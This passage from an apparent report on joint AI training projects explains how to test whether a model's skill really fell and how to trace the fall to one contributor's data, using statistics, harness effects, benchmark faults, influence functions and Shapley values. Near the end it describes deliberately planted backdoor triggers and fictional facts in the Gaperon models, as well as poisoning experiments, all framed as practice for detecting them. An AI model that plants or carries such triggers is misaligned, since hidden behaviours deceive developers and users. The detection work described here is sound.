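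But both models answered the same questions, so the examiners can compare them question by question. Suppose 8 per cent of the questions are newly wrong and 4 per cent are newly right. The other 88 per cent don't affect the difference. The standard error is now

√((0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²)/500) = 0.015,

or 1.5 points, and the same fall is about 2.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in a hundred. Researchers usually call a result significant when it passes 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone does 5 per cent of the time.

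This method requires the old model's answer to every question, or a working copy of the old model to rerun on the test. A project that kept only the overall score would have to use the weaker comparison.

The gain in precision depends on how alike the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a question-by-question comparison is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. In this example, that standard error would be 2 points, and the drop would be just under two standard errors. The figure of 1.5 points assumes two closely related models that seldom disagree.

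The calculation still leaves out luck in training. If the project trained the same model again on the same data, with different random starting weights or the documents in a different order, it would get a somewhat different score. Suppose this run-to-run variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run. Both models are subject to it, so the standard error of the difference becomes

√(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.6 points,

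where the first term is the error from the questions and the other two are the luck of each run. The fall is now only about 1.5 standard errors. This may overstate the uncertainty a little, because some of the luck in training already shows up in the newly right and newly wrong answers. Wang counts the random choices made in training as part of the same noise as variation in a model's answers. But even if the overlap were complete, run-to-run variation alone would give an error of 2.1 points and a result of 1.9 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold.

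The right figure depends on what the members want to decide. Someone choosing between the two models for cyber defence work can use 2.6, because the new model is probably worse at the job, whether the cause is bad data or chance. Someone who suspects the data has to use a figure nearer 1.5, because two runs on identical data could easily differ by this much.

The project will also test many subjects at once. If it runs forty subject tests at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, it should still expect two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. About half of the false alarms will be rises, which won't worry anyone, but someone may be held responsible for each fall.

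The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With forty tests, this raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors. If the standard error is 2.6 points, a score has to fall by about 8.5 points to cross the threshold. In the earlier table on domain share, only the last row shows a fall that large, where 49 of the 50 billion tokens on the subject were worthless. A project that used this rule alone would have few false alarms but would miss almost all smaller real drops.

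A more practical approach is to treat the first round as a screening test, then give both models new questions in the few subjects that look weak. This will usually shrink or eliminate a drop that came from an unlucky choice of questions. A drop caused by an unlucky training run will remain because the retest uses the same model, and only more training runs can distinguish it from an effect of the data.

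### How much scores vary between runs

Few developers train the same large model twice, so published measurements of run-to-run variation come mostly from small models and partial runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one of the more recent measurements, from training a 3-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The three runs had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a test of grammar varied by 1.6 points.

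*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a check that takes less compute. The researchers ran only the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, using different documents each time. The average score stayed within 0.2 points, while accuracy on a common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 per cent. Because the three runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, they probably vary less than three complete runs would.

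In both cases the average is steady because good and bad luck on different tests cancel out. Someone investigating a single subject can't rely on that steadiness, because the subject's score isn't averaged with the others.

Fine-tuning can be much less stable. At the company Sophea AI, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained existing models to reason in Greek and found that accuracy hardly improved (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). For several weeks they blamed the data and built five more data sets to fix it. Then they repeated one training run, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on 1,000 questions, a spread of 7.7 points, larger than every effect they had been trying to explain.

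The low run did worst in logic, scoring 35.6 against 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two runs. It also left out the requested final answer line in 41 per cent of its answers, against 10 and 3 per cent. If this run had been the joint model and a member had just delivered a new collection of logic problems, that member would have been the obvious suspect. Three runs are too few to tell how often a drop this large happens, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the figures may not carry over to a full pretraining run.

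Kirouane and Petrocheilos also worked out how many runs a reliable comparison needs. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 per cent level, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each side of the comparison needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs. Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs on each side for their largest effect, which was 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either. With the 1.5 points assumed in the cyber defence example, a four-point fall would take three runs on each side and a two-point fall would take twelve, before allowing for the choice of questions.

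The verdict depends heavily on the assumed 1.5 points. The common-sense scores in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* have a standard deviation of about 0.9. With that figure, the fall from 70 to 66 per cent is 2.0 standard errors, which just passes the threshold. With the 4.4 points from the Greek experiment, it is 0.6. A project has to measure the variation in its own training, separately for each subject, before it can decide what counts as a drop.

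Comparing scores across the last few checkpoints of a single run is a first step that takes little compute. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. The tests whose scores varied most between these models were mostly the ones whose scores also fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of a single run. For example, accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions varied within a 1.7-point range over the final 30 checkpoints of one model. Comparing checkpoints can therefore identify which subject tests are unreliable, but it can't replace repeated runs when a member's reputation is at stake.

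Scores also vary when the same finished model repeats a test, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. The score from a single attempt at each problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they counted. Setting the model to choose its most likely words didn't remove the variation.

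Scores on small tests vary more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when the same models repeat mathematics tests. One of these tests, from a 2024 American competition, has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds about 3 points.

This kind of variation is the easiest to reduce, because the project only has to run the test more often and average the results. In an example from Wang, two models trained from the same checkpoint differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified when the comparison used one answer per question. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This doesn't remove chance effects on a whole training run, because each model's five checkpoints come from the same run.

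### When the test set-up changes the score

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, the program that presents the tasks, passes on the model's answers and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the model has to learn by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra's best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

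Those two results also used different settings for how long the model should reason, though the weights and training data were unchanged. With both at the maximum, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. With both on low, they were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. If a joint project had made the opposite changes between testing two versions of its model, the new version would have seemed to lose most of its ability, and an audit of the data would have found nothing.

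People easily overlook a change of harness once a figure starts to circulate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Astra also scored much higher than Sol on the standard harness, but the published comparison exaggerated the gap by 37 points.

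Hardware can also affect tests in which a model writes and runs programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computer configuration can shift scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. A program that runs out of memory or time counts as a failure even if its code is correct. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, responded in version 4.0 by measuring how much time, processing power and memory each task needs.

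A project can avoid most of these errors by running the old and new models with the same harness, settings and machines. It should repeat the comparison in a second harness before opening an investigation, because the first may suit the old model better.

### Faulty questions in public benchmarks

Some of the questions may be broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model often failed them, and found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. Because the sample favoured hard problems, the proportion for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 or so faulty problems already make up 16 per cent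 of it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which a human-supervised automated review flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 (34.1 per cent) broken. Some tasks had checks that were too strict. Others had checks so loose that an incomplete repair could pass, a fault the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

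These faults make a real decline harder to see. If nobody can pass 30 per cent of the tasks, a six-point drop on the sound ones lowers the overall score by only 4.2 points. Loose checks hide a decline more directly, because a model that starts producing half-finished repairs still gets credit for them.

Repairing a benchmark can hide a real drop. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 systems by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order. Someone who compared a new model's score on the repaired version with an old model's published score could therefore miss a large drop, so the old model has to be rerun on the repaired version too.

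### Private tests for each subject

Models can also do well on a public test because they have seen the answers. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

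If test questions leak into the contributed data, a subject's score could stay high while the model's skill declines. Such leaks can be innocent, since a university's archive may well include past exam papers. Each important subject therefore needs a private test that no contributor has seen. OpenAI cites its GDPval benchmark as an example, because experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the answers, but it admits that this approach takes a lot of resources.

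The people who write the questions should not work for the member that supplied most of the data on the subject, or the answer key may contain the same errors as the data. The evaluators should run the test on their own machines, keep each model's answers and replace part of the questions after every release. Private questions can be as faulty as public ones, and fewer people will check them, so a second group of experts should answer them before any model does.

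Part of each test should ask about specific facts, since broad exams missed the damage in Alber and colleagues' medical experiment. These questions should require free-text answers and be asked in several wordings, which helps examiners tell a guess from a learned error.

Another part should consist of long tasks, such as investigating a simulated break-in from the first alert to the final report, because small losses build up over many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has to get every one right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect its chances in the others. A model that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps completes 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, of the tasks. At 97 per cent, it completes only 54 per cent. Examiners could easily dismiss the two-point loss on a test of single steps, but the loss on whole tasks would stand out with as few as fifty tasks. Real models sometimes notice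 and correct their mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

Subjects are hardest to test when one member has nearly all the expertise as well as nearly all the data. For the reactor that only one country runs, the other members may find nobody outside that country who can write the questions. They could still ask it for fault reports written after it delivered its data, and test whether the model can diagnose the faults. The model can't have trained on those reports, but the other members would still depend on the same country for the answers.

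## Tracing a drop to one member's contribution

Suppose ten members supplied data for a joint model, and the finished model scores four points lower in cyber defence than a reference run on trusted data. Repeated tests confirm the gap. Investigators can then narrow down the cause in five steps, roughly in order of cost:

1. Rule out causes other than the members' data, such as changes in code, settings, hardware or later training.
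2. Find the checkpoint at which the skill fell behind.
3. List what the model trained on just before that checkpoint.
4. Rank the suspects by data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data changed the model's behaviour.
5. Repeat the training with the leading suspect's data removed or replaced, and see whether the skill comes back.

The first four steps only identify suspect contributions. Retraining is the one step that shows what the model would have been like without a contribution, and a project can do this for a few suspects at most.

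### Causes other than the members' data

A model can perform poorly even when there is no partner to suspect. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained at the French research institute Inria on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Their benchmark scores lagged behind those of most similar models. The team listed technical choices that might have hurt performance but that it lacked the means to test at full scale. For example, its training program packed several documents together and let the model use text from one when processing the next, and it used 16-bit arithmetic to save memory. The team had also changed the data mixture often during one run. Godey and colleagues doubt that any of this mattered much. They think the scores mainly reflect limited computing power and their decision to select web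 pages for good writing instead of educational content.

A joint project can make a similar list of possible causes other than the data by comparing the weak run's code, settings and machines with those of the reference run. The more closely these match, the fewer of these causes remain.

Testing the model before and after each training stage shows whether later training caused the drop. Inria's 24-billion-parameter model fell further behind comparable models during supervised fine-tuning, which made the team question its own post-training process. If a joint model's cyber score is normal after pretraining and low after post-training, investigators should start with the post-training data and settings.

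The project's own filter can also change a score. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among about 100,000 web documents and ran four quality filters over them. The filter Ai2 used for OLMo 2 ranked all 25 general knowledge and school mathematics questions in the top 5 per cent. A strict filter of this kind would therefore keep leaked test questions while discarding most other text. If a project switches filters, the leaked answers may disappear and the score may fall, even though the model is no less skilled and no member has done anything wrong.

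A large share of a test's questions can leak into training data. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1 per cent in OLMo 1's. All ten models they tested scored 4 to 8.5 points higher on those questions than on the others, though they caution that this may be because the leaked questions are easier.

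### Finding where the skill fell behind

To find when the drop began, investigators run the subject test on checkpoints from the joint model and the reference run, matched by number of training tokens. They need both because a bad contribution may slow the joint model's progress without lowering its score. The training log then lists the data used to train the joint model between the two checkpoints where the gap opened.

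The log is much less useful when the project has shuffled all members' data together. Suppose one member supplied 2 per cent of the documents and the model trains on 10 million documents between checkpoints. About 200,000 of them will come from that member, and chance will typically change this number by only about 440, or 0.2 per cent. Because every interval contains almost the same amount of each member's data, a bad contribution opens the gap gradually from the start of training, and there is no specific date to investigate. A sudden gap in a well-shuffled run would instead suggest a change in the code, settings, hardware or mixture.

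A project could in principle vary each member's share of the training data between intervals, on a schedule fixed in advance, and check whether progress in the skill changes with any member's share. But the effect within one interval would be small, and changing the mixture itself affects training, so the project would have to try this on small models first.

Investigators can also look for where within a subject the model is weak. Early in training, the Inria team noticed that its 1.5-billion-parameter model did poorly on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short text. They split the questions by origin. The finished model scored 53.8 per cent on questions from the how-to site WikiHow and 48.8 per cent on questions from video captions, while a similar OLMo 2 model scored 72.4 and 59.7. Godey and colleagues attribute most of the overall gap to the WikiHow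 questions and suspect that other models had seen more WikiHow pages in training. But missing WikiHow pages can explain only part of the weakness, because the model also trails by 11 points on the caption questions.

In the cyber defence example, investigators could split the questions into phishing, malware and network intrusions. If performance drops only on the intrusion questions, a member whose archive consists mostly of phishing reports becomes a more likely suspect than one that supplied malware analyses.

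### Searching the data for a wrong answer

If the model has learned a specific wrong answer, investigators can search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's open models by finding passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. For one of the models, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

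The tool is fast because its developers sort every position in the training text beforehand by the words that follow it, which puts identical phrases next to each other. For each starting point in the answer, a single lookup then finds the longest matching phrase. The tool keeps the matches that are long and contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

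Suppose the joint model names the wrong product for a chemical reaction. Investigators find the same error in 400 training documents, 380 of them from one archive, and the right product in 50 others. If the model's answers match these proportions, it will be wrong 400 times out of 450, or 89 per cent of the time. Without the archive, 20 documents would give the wrong product and 50 the right one, so the model would be wrong 29 per cent of the time. The archive is therefore an obvious suspect, and the investigators can test whether removing it produces the predicted drop in wrong answers.

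A verbatim match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model may have learned the claim from documents with different wording. The search can also find nothing when the error is a rule. A model that has learned the muddled star catalogue's conversion from parsecs to light-years could give a wrong distance for a star that the catalogue doesn't mention, and no document would contain that number.

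Missing knowledge is even harder to trace this way because there is no text to find. If nobody supplied data on a reaction, the model will guess, and the wording of its guess will match unrelated documents. Investigators can search for the correct statement and find that the training data hardly mentions it, but they can't tell from the search which of the ten members who failed to supply it should have. They need an agreed specification of what each member was to deliver.

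### Ranking documents with influence functions

A project that trained its model with source labels, as in DebugLM, can query the model for them. Otherwise, investigators have to infer the source from the finished model. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such inference gives only probable sources.

The best-known method is the influence function. It estimates how the model's error on a test question would change if one document had been missing from the training data:

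change in error ≈ (1/N) · g_test · H⁻¹ · g_doc

N is the number of training documents. The gradient g_doc lists, for each weight, how much a small increase in that weight would change the model's error on the document. The gradient g_test lists the same for the test question. H, the Hessian, is a table of how these effects change as the weights change.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. g_doc measures how hard the document pulls on each weight. Multiplying by H⁻¹ and dividing by N gives how far the weights would move if the document were removed. Multiplying by g_test gives the resulting change in the test error. A positive result means the error would rise without the document, so the document helped. A negative result means the error would fall, so the document is a suspect.

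An example with a single weight shows the calculation. Suppose the weight is the model's estimate of a physical quantity, and five training documents give the values 4, 6, 8, 16 and 16. Training settles on the average, 10. If the right value is 6 and the error is half the squared distance from it, the error is 8. Each document that gives 16 has a gradient of 10 − 16 = −6, and H is 1 here, so removing one of them would move the weight by about −6/5 = −1.2. The test gradient is 10 − 6 = 4, so the estimated change in error is 4 × −1.2 = −4.8. Retraining on the other four values gives an average of 8.5 and an error of 3.125, a fall of 4.875, which is close to the estimate.

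For a language model with 7 billion weights, however, H would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so researchers use approximations. The simplest leaves out H and compares the two gradients directly. A more accurate one, K-FAC, replaces H with much smaller tables for each layer. Before 2023, nobody had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reported an approximation that worked on models with up to 52 billion.

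The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights would lower the error. Developers usually stop well before that.

### From single documents to whole contributions

A joint project needs a score for each member, which may have supplied millions of documents. Wang and colleagues, whose work on data mixtures came up earlier, score a whole group of documents by adding up their gradients and multiplying the total by H⁻¹ only once, which saves a great deal of computing. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the result is exactly the sum of the documents' separate scores. It therefore accounts for interactions between documents no better than that sum does, although Wang and colleagues present it as an improvement for that reason.

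That sum can be badly wrong even when every separate score is right. In the example with one weight, each of the two documents with the value 16 has a score of −4.8, so their sum is −9.6. But the model's total error is only 8, and retraining without both documents removes all of it, because the average is then the correct 6.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction. If u is the estimated movement of the weights when the whole group is gone, and H_f describes how the test error curves as the weights move, they estimate

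change in error ≈ g_test · u + ½ · u · H_f · u.

In the example, u is −2.4 and H_f is 1, so the correction adds 2.88 and the estimate becomes −6.72. This is closer to the true −8, though now too small in magnitude.

The correction is usually positive for a group of similar documents, so the plain sum usually makes a suspected member look worse than it is. It exaggerates how much the model would gain without harmful documents and understates how much it would lose without useful ones. This would most affect a member whose archive consists of near-identical incident reports.

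Heo and colleagues tested their corrected formula on six small models, none of them a language model, by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. They compared the real effects with the estimates using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Plain sums did well in the easiest case but no better than chance in the hardest ones. The corrected formula had a higher correlation than plain sums in all six, by as much as 0.67.

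They also used both formulas to pick about 13,500 training examples from a pool of 270,000 for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Across seven tests, the model averaged 57.3 with examples chosen using the plain scores, 63.0 with random examples and 66.9 with examples chosen using the corrected scores. On school mathematics, it scored 19 per cent with the plain-score examples and 47 per cent with random ones. The examples with the highest separate scores were probably too similar to one another. A project that added up plain scores for each member would rely on the same arithmetic, although finding bad data is a different task from choosing good data.

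### How reliable the rankings are

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to the approximations to H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in what the model does. Better approximations would not solve the last of these.

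In a later pretraining experiment, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the documents with the highest scores really contain what the model learned. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and removed the sentences that could teach it. They trained one model on all the text and another on the reduced text, then kept the test items that only the first model got right, so they knew, at least roughly, which sentences had taught the model those answers. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

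With the best version of the method, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern in "There are few cars". For choosing correctly between "himself" and "herself", the figure was 30 per cent for the largest model, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent, and 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the answer without stating it. For the Wikipedia model and one version of the method, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. So if a joint model gives a wrong answer about a reactor part, harmless documents that mention the reactor could fill the top of the list. Their owner would look guilty mainly because it wrote a lot about reactors. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame".

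The researchers scored each training sentence for the right answer and for a wrong one, then took the difference, which cancels whatever the two answers have in common. This was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns. Investigators of a wrong fact have both the model's answer and the correct one, so they should use the difference. The results come from small models, each trained once, so they may not hold for a frontier-scale model.

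Scores look more reliable when they are used only to identify which source a document came from. In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Amiri (2025) fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 10,700 examples from six sources. For 83.1 per cent of the test items, the top-ranked training example came from the same source as the test item, against 16.7 per cent by chance. But the sources included news stories, mathematics, database queries and Java code, which are much easier to tell apart than ten members' incident reports would be.

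Another test compared the damage from removing the top-ranked examples with the damage from removing random ones. In each case, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was retrained without 40 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25.23 to 26.80 without the top-ranked examples and to 26.49 without a random selection, so the ranking was only slightly better than random selection at finding the examples that mattered most.

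Another family of methods follows the training run step by step instead of looking only at the finished model. For a single weight, the effect of leaving a document out of one step is roughly

η · g_test · (1 − η₁h₁) · (1 − η₂h₂) · … · g_doc,

where η is the size of the adjustment at that step, and each bracket shows how one later step shrinks or enlarges the difference. This doesn't assume that training has settled, but it requires far more saved information. Each bracket is an approximation, and a document from early in training has many brackets after it.

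Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how well such estimates match the real effect of leaving an example out of one step. Existing versions assume a simple rule for adjusting the weights, whereas most developers use a more complicated one called AdamW. Deng and colleagues wrote a version for AdamW, which improved the rank correlation in every setting:

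| Model | Step size | Simple rule | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The estimates were less accurate when training steps were larger and, in tests on small image classifiers, for examples used further from the end of training. They are therefore better suited to investigating a contribution to the last stage, when developers shrink the steps, than data from the main stage. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error of each score without retraining, and on small models the estimated error correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89. Investigators could use it to set aside scores with large estimated errors.

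These results support using attribution to decide which members' data to examine first, but they don't justify accusing anyone based on a score.

### Counterfactual runs

A counterfactual run repeats the training with one member's contribution changed and everything else the same, including the number of tokens. The investigators have to decide what replaces the contribution. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing data, reweighting it and replacing a mixture raise different questions, and that an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

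As in the trial runs before admission, general web text makes a poor comparison. Suppose the joint model scores 66 in chemistry with a member's archive in the mixture, 64 with web text in its place and 70 with trusted chemistry documents in its place. The comparison with web text makes the archive look harmless, and only the comparison with trusted documents shows that it lowered the score by four points. If nobody else has sound data on the subject, investigators can only make the comparison with web text.

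Removing accurate data can raise a model's score, so a rise doesn't prove that the removed data was bad. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about particular facts, their model began to get some other facts right. For example, removing accurate sentences about Warsaw could lead the model to answer correctly that the capital of the Czech Republic is Prague, because Warsaw was no longer competing as an answer. Investigators should therefore read the suspect documents as well as the scores.

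The opposite mistake can happen when the harmful material makes up a small part of otherwise useful documents. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of a small model's toxic language. Training without the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by 10 per cent at most. Training without half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but also worsened the model's predictions by 21 per cent. When they acted on individual tokens instead, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. In a joint project, retraining without a member's entire archive may change the results little, because losing its good documents cancels the gain from losing its bad ones. A second run that replaces only the suspect part would give a clearer answer.

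Repeating full-size runs for every member would take too much compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth as much. Leaving out each of ten members in turn, with three repeats each to allow for run-to-run variation, takes 30 small runs. Three more runs on the full mixture, for comparison, bring the total to about a third of the compute needed to train the large model.

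But a small model's results may not hold for a large one, and the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford's filtering did more damage to larger models, whereas the planted text in Graf and colleagues' experiment lasted best in the smallest. A small model may also miss rare facts that a large one learns, so removing them would make no difference in a small run. In the toxicity work, however, tokens selected with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters, though only on the same body of text. None of these experiments left out one contributor at both small and frontier scale.

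Investigators can reduce the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion about the large model from small runs by running the comparison at three or four model sizes. If the drop in score from a contribution stays steady or grows with size, the contribution probably lowered the large model's score too. If the drop shrinks with size, they should not assume that the small runs explain the large model's score.

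If the suspect data was added in a late stage of training, investigators can test its effect on the large model itself. They go back to the last checkpoint before the data was added and repeat the rest of the stage with trusted data instead, which takes a small fraction of the compute used for the whole run. This doesn't work for data that the project shuffled through the main stage, because every saved checkpoint was already trained on some of it. Further training on clean data would then show whether the model can recover, but not what caused the weakness.

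### When two members' data interact

Changing one contribution at a time can mislead investigators when the effect of one member's data depends on another's. Suppose two members, A and B, supply data on cyber defence, and the joint model scores 6 points below a model trained with trusted data in place of both contributions.

In one case, A's and B's archives both leave out network intrusions. A complete archive from either member would have taught the model enough, so the 6-point loss appears only when both are incomplete. Replacing either member's data with trusted data restores all 6 points. Each member therefore seems responsible for the whole loss, and the blame adds up to 12 points.

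In another case, both archives contain the same false rule, and each repeats it often enough to outweigh the correct documents. Replacing only A's data or only B's restores nothing, because the model still learns the false rule from the other archive. Neither member seems to blame, although replacing both archives with trusted data would restore 6 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives a sensible total in both cases. Investigators replace every member's data with trusted data, then restore the real contributions one at a time, measuring how much each one lowers the score. They repeat this for every possible order and average each member's results.

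| Case | Order | Loss when A joins | Loss when B joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A, then B | 0 | 6 |
| Both needed | B, then A | 6 | 0 |
| Either enough | A, then B | 6 | 0 |
| Either enough | B, then A | 0 | 6 |

Each member's average is 3 points in both cases, and the two averages always add up to the real loss. But in the first case the project can fix the model by replacing either archive, while in the second it has to replace both. Investigators should therefore report the scores of the separate runs along with the Shapley values. An equal division of the loss also doesn't mean that the members were equally careless or that either meant harm.

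Calculating the exact Shapley value requires training a model on every mixture of the members' data. Two members require four mixtures: trusted data only, A's data, B's data, and both. Each additional member doubles the number, so ten members require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million, not counting repeat runs. Zhang and Amiri call the Shapley value computationally prohibitive for large models, but they mean a value for every training example, which takes far more computation than one for each member. Investigators can estimate each member's value by sampling random orders in which to add the members' data. With ten members, each order requires at most nine new mixtures besides the ones with no members' data and all members' data, so twenty orders require at most 182.

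Chance differences between runs also make the Shapley value uncertain. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a Shapley value for two members calculated from single runs has the same standard deviation, so the result would be 3 points, give or take 1.5. Averaging four runs of each mixture would halve that uncertainty.

A simpler plan makes two kinds of run for each member. The first replaces only that member's data with trusted data, and the second keeps only that member's data and replaces everyone else's. Ten members need 22 mixtures. With the missing intrusions, the first kind shows a recovery of 6 points for each member, and the second shows no loss. With the false rule, the first kind shows no recovery, and the second shows a loss. The plan could still miss a fault that takes three or more members to produce.

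If each member's data trains a separate module, as in FlexOlmo, all 1,024 combinations of ten members' data could be tested, one round of tests each, with no new training. But switching a module off only shows how the model performs without that member's data. As in the chemistry example, it is more useful to know how the model would perform with sound data in its place.

### Practising on planted faults

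In a real investigation, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a project can't tell from experience how often its investigators are wrong. It can find out by planting a harmless fault in a training run and asking them to trace it.

In a similar small-scale test, Zhang and Amiri flipped the labels of 20 per cent of a text classifier's training examples and checked whether influence scores could pick them out. Given one mislabelled and one correct example, the scores ranked the mislabelled one as more harmful 79 to 94 per cent of the time on average, depending on the data set. Random errors in a fifth of the data are much easier to find than a few wrong documents in a member's large and otherwise sound archive.

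The Gaperon models offer more realistic practice. The Inria team put three kinds of harmless altered data into every model's pretraining so that other researchers could study how to detect it. These include fictional knowledge and trigger sequences that affect which language the model writes in. The team released the training data, the code and hundreds of checkpoints, so investigators can practise every step from dating a change to retraining on corrected data. The models were also trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, much more than in most poisoning experiments. Souly and colleagues, for instance, used at most about 260 billion.

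The fictional knowledge is more useful for a joint project than the language switching, which is a backdoor. Even so, an invented fact has no correct documents to compete with, so it is easier to teach and probably easier to trace than a false claim about real chemistry. Neither change was meant to make the model worse at a skill. The team has also published what it did, so investigators could look up the answer.

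A joint project should therefore run its own exercises with small models. A separate team would choose the fault and the member whose data carries it, with that member's consent, and keep both secret from the investigators. Some faults should be invented facts and others gaps, such as a harmless topic removed from one archive. The investigators would get the same logs, checkpoints and budget as in a real case.

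Some of the runs should contain no planted fault, because false accusations are easy to overlook. Suppose investigators name the right member in 8 of 10 runs with a fault, and accuse somebody in 2 of 10 runs without one. If a member's data causes only one in ten real drops, then out of 100 drops the investigators would correctly name a member in 8 and wrongly accuse one in 18, so more than two-thirds of their accusations would be false.

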